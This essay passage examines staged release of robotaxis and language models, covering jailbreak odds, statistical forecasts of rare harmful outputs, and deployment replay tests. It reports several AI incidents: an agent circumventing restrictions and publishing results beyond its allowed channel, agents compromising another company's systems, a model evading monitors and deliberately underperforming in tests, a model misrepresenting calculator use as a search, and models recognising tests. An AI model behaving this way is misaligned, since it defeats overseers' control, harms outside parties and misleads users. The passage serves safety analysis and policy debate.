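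The main objection is that nobody can write a rule for every surprise. A halt can also do harm, since passengers may switch to more dangerous transport and cars that stop immediately can block an ambulance. The rule should therefore set a minimum response, authorise a named person to go further without waiting for approval, and specify how the cars will leave the road. For example, if the typical wait for remote assistance stays above one minute for five minutes, the rule might require cars to accept no new trips and drive to parking places. San Francisco has asked the state to require companies to have emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, update them as they expand, and practise them with local agencies on request.

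## Applying the method to language models and agents

A robotaxi company chooses which streets its cars use and how many cars to add. Developers of language models have less control over what their systems will encounter, and use can grow much faster. A language model learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next word or part of a word, and with further training it can answer questions and write programs. An agent is a system in which a model also takes actions, such as running programs or sending messages.

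### An open domain and deliberate attacks

BMW could list the roads, speeds and weather in which its traffic-jam system would work. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't write a similar list, because people can type anything into it. The developer can limit which tools an agent may use, how long it may work unchecked, and who may have an account. These limits reduce the harm a failure can do, but testers still don't know which requests to expect.

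Some users also search for failures on purpose. A jailbreak is a prompt (the text a user sends) that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Once someone posts a working jailbreak online, its use can jump from almost nothing to thousands of times a day. Attackers can also succeed by repeating a prompt that rarely works, because models usually choose their words partly at random. If a prompt works 1.7% of the time, the chance that it works at least once in 100 attempts is 82%.

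OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with ten jailbreaks of that kind would still have about a three-in-five chance of getting at least one past the model, if each jailbreak's success were independent of the others. Other safeguards, such as classifiers that check for misuse, would then have to stop the attack.

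A software company can give millions of people access to a model in a day, whereas a taxi company has to pay for every car it adds. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) says that tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in service answer billions a day. By the rule of three, even a million test queries without a failure would allow a failure rate of up to three in a million, or 3,000 failures a day at a billion daily queries. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that events that are almost impossible to observe in testing will therefore occur in public use.

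### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and his co-authors, most of whom worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed a way to forecast these failures from a small test. An ordinary test records whether each response was harmful, so 1,000 harmless responses don't show which queries came close to causing harm. The researchers instead measure each query's elicitation probability, p, the probability that a response to it shows the behaviour in question. They can estimate p by sampling many responses and counting those that show the behaviour, or, for one particular answer, calculate p from the probabilities the model gives to each word.

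The forecast then takes five steps, with natural logarithms throughout.

1. **Convert each probability to a score.** The score is ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. It can be any number, positive or negative, so every score converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.
2. **Rank the scores.** In a test of m queries, the share of all queries that score higher than the i-th highest is about i/(m + 1).
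3. **Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores.** If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the line is log S(ψ) = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
4. **Extend the line.** Let Q be the score that one query in n exceeds. Then S(Q) = 1/n, so −log n = aQ + b, and Q = −(log n + b)/a.
5. **Convert the score back.** The forecast for the worst of n queries is p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

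Step 4 of the published paper has −(log n − b)/a, which doesn't follow from the previous line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the correct sign.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.000001, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.0001. Their scores are −2.63 and −2.22, and the line through these points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5. For 100,000 queries, log n is 11.5, so the forecast score Q is about −1.41 and the probability p is about 0.017. The worst query would produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, though an ordinary test of 1,000 queries would probably have found nothing. With the wrong sign for b, p would be 0.996.

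A quicker way to check the result is to divide −log p by 1.5 for each tenfold increase in the number of queries on this line. It falls from 13.8 to 9.2, 6.1 and 4.1, and e^(−4.1) is about 0.017. If the line stayed straight up to a billion queries, the forecast would be about 0.45, but Jones and colleagues checked their method only up to a thousand times the size of the test.

The researchers expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample tends to follow one of three patterns. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, log S is nearly straight in the tail. They give reasons to expect this pattern for their score but do not prove it.

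Queries that are each unlikely to elicit a behaviour can together pose a high risk. If each of 100,000 queries had an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, there would be a 63% chance that at least one response showed the behaviour. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast this combined risk as well as the risk from the worst query. They also forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen limit.

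### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiment, the researchers chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each question, all meant to get a harmful answer. For each of four models, the researchers then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared the results with those of a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

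The straight-line forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to think a model is ready.

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these misses probably involve tiny probabilities, since the average difference between forecast and actual probability was less than 0.02. But a developer couldn't treat any single forecast as precise.

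Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole responses and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. In some cases, no test query had an elicitation probability above 0.5, but a query in the larger set did. The forecast predicted 75% of these cases.

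The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues simulated attackers who don't change their approach in response to the model, but acknowledge that real attackers may. A developer can take test queries from past use or a small trial, but people may use a new model in new ways.

### Later tests of the method

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast of the worst case was too low.

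They give two reasons why this can happen. The scores may rise faster than a straight line, or the test set may lack a rare kind of prompt that real use contains. Suppose that, in the earlier example, one query in 10,000 is of an unusual kind with an elicitation probability of 0.5. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of them, while 100,000 real queries would include about ten. The forecast would still be 0.017, about thirty times too low. Fitting the line more carefully wouldn't help, because the ten highest scores would all come from familiar kinds of query. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests feeding more precise estimates of each elicitation probability into the forecast, but that wouldn't help here either.

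*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports better results for a related forecast. It used 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases of each, and predicted the risk in 70% of these queries from a random 30%. The split seems to have been by individual paraphrase. If so, the test was easy, because the 30% sample included paraphrases of nearly every request in the other 70%. The chance that all 25 paraphrases of a request ended up in the larger part is 0.7²⁵, or about one in 7,500.

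Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model, instead of changing the forecast, so that the line fitted to a small set of prompts predicts the highest scores in a larger set. In an artificial game where users try to extract a secret password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced it by a factor of 3.2. The retrained models had at most 8 billion parameters. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model could learn to lower its measured score without becoming safer. Developers should therefore check a retrained model with measurements that the training didn't use.

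Searching for bad prompts, or for crashes in a simulator, doesn't measure how common failures are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) combines a search with an estimate of frequency. Its program keeps the worst share of a random sample of prompts, generates similar prompts that are at least as bad, and repeats the process. If it keeps the worst tenth three times, and a fifth of the final sample causes failures, the estimated failure rate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

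That rate applies only to the distribution the program draws its prompts from. Eshra and colleagues generate theirs with a mathematical formula, and their estimates varied greatly when they changed the distribution. They say the results are useful for comparing models under controlled conditions but don't estimate how often failures occur in real use.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers who already have a model in service can use a version of shadow mode to test its successor on real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes a past conversation, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write another. Software checks the new responses for unwanted behaviour. After release, OpenAI runs the same checks on real use and compares the results with its forecasts.

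In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. A typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Their worst error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator but present this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2, a 21-fold difference. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, which may be easier to fix than changes in what users ask.

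Assuming that nothing would change was surprisingly hard to improve on. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in only 11 of 20 categories of behaviour. It did better on the changes a developer most needs to know about. Among the 11 categories where rates changed by at least half, it was more accurate in 8.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would occur 5,000 times daily. The straight-line forecast is designed for rarer failures, but both methods depend on past queries resembling future ones.

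### From GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI was an early user of staged release for language models. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could continue a passage of text, but published only a small version. It withheld the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared people would use the model to produce misleading news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Some researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger and made its work harder to check. By November, others had trained and published a model of the same size.

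With GPT-2, OpenAI published each version's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run the model. It could withhold the next version but couldn't take back any it had already published. With GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI kept the weights on its own computers and let selected customers send queries over the internet. This arrangement lets a developer monitor use, close accounts and withdraw the model.

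GPT-6 Astra also reached users in stages. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it could not rule out that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and then planned to give access to more people who defend computer systems.

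The general release began on 3 September with some cybersecurity customers. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reported that other paying customers would follow, but not users of the free service or the cheapest paid plan. Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that Business customers and those on the more expensive Pro plans began to get access a day later. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) said the initial limit was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities, and compared the release to Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model.

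One day of use can expose common faults, but it is far too short to reveal rare ones or misuse that comes to light months later. The separate limit on advanced cybersecurity work probably mattered more for safety, since it kept the most dangerous capability from most users. But a good record with vetted testers is little evidence of how the safeguards would withstand the public. Opening access to everyone brings in more attackers, so the conditions become harder, as they do when a taxi service expands from a dry city to a snowy one.

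### A pause in internal use

A company's own staff are often the first users of a new model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an agent that could work on a problem for very long periods. During limited internal use, the agent sometimes kept trying to get round restrictions where earlier models would have given up. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour, partly because an agent can take steps that each look acceptable but together lead to a result nobody would approve.

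OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines the whole series of actions and can pause the work. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited internal access and said several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

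This follows the procedure described earlier for handling a surprise. But the replay used situations that OpenAI already knew about, so it is weak evidence about new ones. The company also made all the judgments itself, and its account doesn't include the number of tasks the agent completed after its return. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on the rate of serious failures.

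### Where steps do not protect

Stopping a release after a harmful event can prevent later ones, but it doesn't make the first event less likely. Suppose a system causes a disaster once in a billion queries and the company plans a billion queries. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%, whether the company releases the system all at once or in ten stages. Releasing in stages lowers this chance only if the company learns something before the disaster that makes it stop or repair the system. With robotaxis, most of the benefit comes from preventing later injuries, but stopping after the first event is not enough if that event could kill thousands of people.

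Near misses may give a warning, but some harms have no mild version that people would notice. If a model helps someone plan an attack, the company may not find out for months, and it can't take the information back. In the meantime, the record would show no harm and seem to justify the next stage of deployment.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. A developer can find some faults by first offering the model only on its own computers. But anyone who has the weights can run the model without monitoring or retrain it to stop refusing requests, so a good record under the developer's control is weak evidence that modified copies will be safe. The developer needs evidence about those uses before it publishes the weights.

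Some systems also behave differently at small scale. Ten agents that can exchange messages form 45 pairs, while 1,000 agents form 499,500, so a 100-fold increase in agents produces an 11,100-fold increase in pairs. A trial with ten agents may therefore reveal almost nothing about a failure that requires two agents to interact. San Francisco's power cut exposed a similar problem at Waymo, whose confirmation requests overwhelmed its staff only once the fleet was large.

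A model may also behave differently if it can recognise a test. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, the model labelled almost 100% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Replaying past conversations therefore seems to reduce the problem, but it can't show how a model would act if it had an opportunity that those conversations didn't contain.

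Gradual release depends on monitors to detect unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. In adversarial tests, it could also deliberately underperform without being detected. OpenAI adds that these results come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violated safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The results don't show that Astra would hide its behaviour in ordinary use, but they do mean that if monitors detect no problems in the first stage of a release, this is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a model that couldn't evade them.

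Finally, a trial can affect people outside the company. In one of the incidents that led OpenAI to pause its long-running agent, the agent was told to post its results only to an internal messaging service, but it also submitted them to a public software project. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several outsiders had already used the method in their own work. The result was harmless because the method was just a faster way to train a small model, but OpenAI could not withdraw the method.

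In a separate and more serious incident, agents in a cybersecurity test compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later built tests based on this incident that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model with a true rate of 3% could still make no attempts in 100 tests, and Astra may have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The first stage of a release therefore begins when the company first runs the system, and safeguards have to be ready by then.

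### The argument over learning from release

Developers argue that they can't learn everything they need to know in a laboratory. OpenAI says no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It also says the long-running agent showed the value of starting small, because it found the problems before more people had access. Real conversations also make later tests more realistic. Supporters of gradual release say it also gives the public and governments time to adapt, and lets defenders of computer systems use a powerful model before attackers can.

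Critics reply that this is experimenting on the public, which raises the same consent problem as robotaxis. Competition also gives companies a reason to shorten the stages. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, argued that developers should build powerful AI systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. By that standard, a developer shouldn't rely on a release to find out whether a model is dangerous.

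The developers' argument is more convincing for failures that are fairly common, easy to notice and possible to repair. Nobody could have listed all the ways people use chatbots, and a company that waited for a complete list would never release one. But when the harm can't be undone, the critics have the better argument, because a developer can't wait for a disaster to learn what to fix. It needs strong evidence of safety before the first stage, or it has to withhold the tools and access that make the harm possible.

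Outsiders could judge the developers' claim more easily if companies published their forecasts before each release and the results afterwards. OpenAI did part of this for GPT-5.4: it finalized its predictions before looking at the results and later reported the 21-fold error. A regulator could require companies to publish both forecasts and results for every stage, along with the number of queries and the results that would halt the release.
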